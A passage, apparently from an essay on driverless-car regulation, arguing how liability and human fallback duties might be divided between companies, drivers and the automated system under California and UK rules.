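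However, someone can still be held accountable when no human is expected to take over in an emergency. Under California's new rules, police can cite a company for a traffic violation by its driverless car, and the UK Act makes a company responsible for how its system drives. Neither law would settle every question of fault.

The argument from human judgement is stronger, but it applies mostly to decisions people have time to make. A person can decide whether to set out in thick fog, take over a kilometre before known roadworks or work out how to move a stopped car. If the law gave people these duties and required the machine to handle the first ten seconds without them, it would keep most of the benefit of human judgement. Cars whose fallback isn't good enough would have to drive themselves on fewer roads or not at all.
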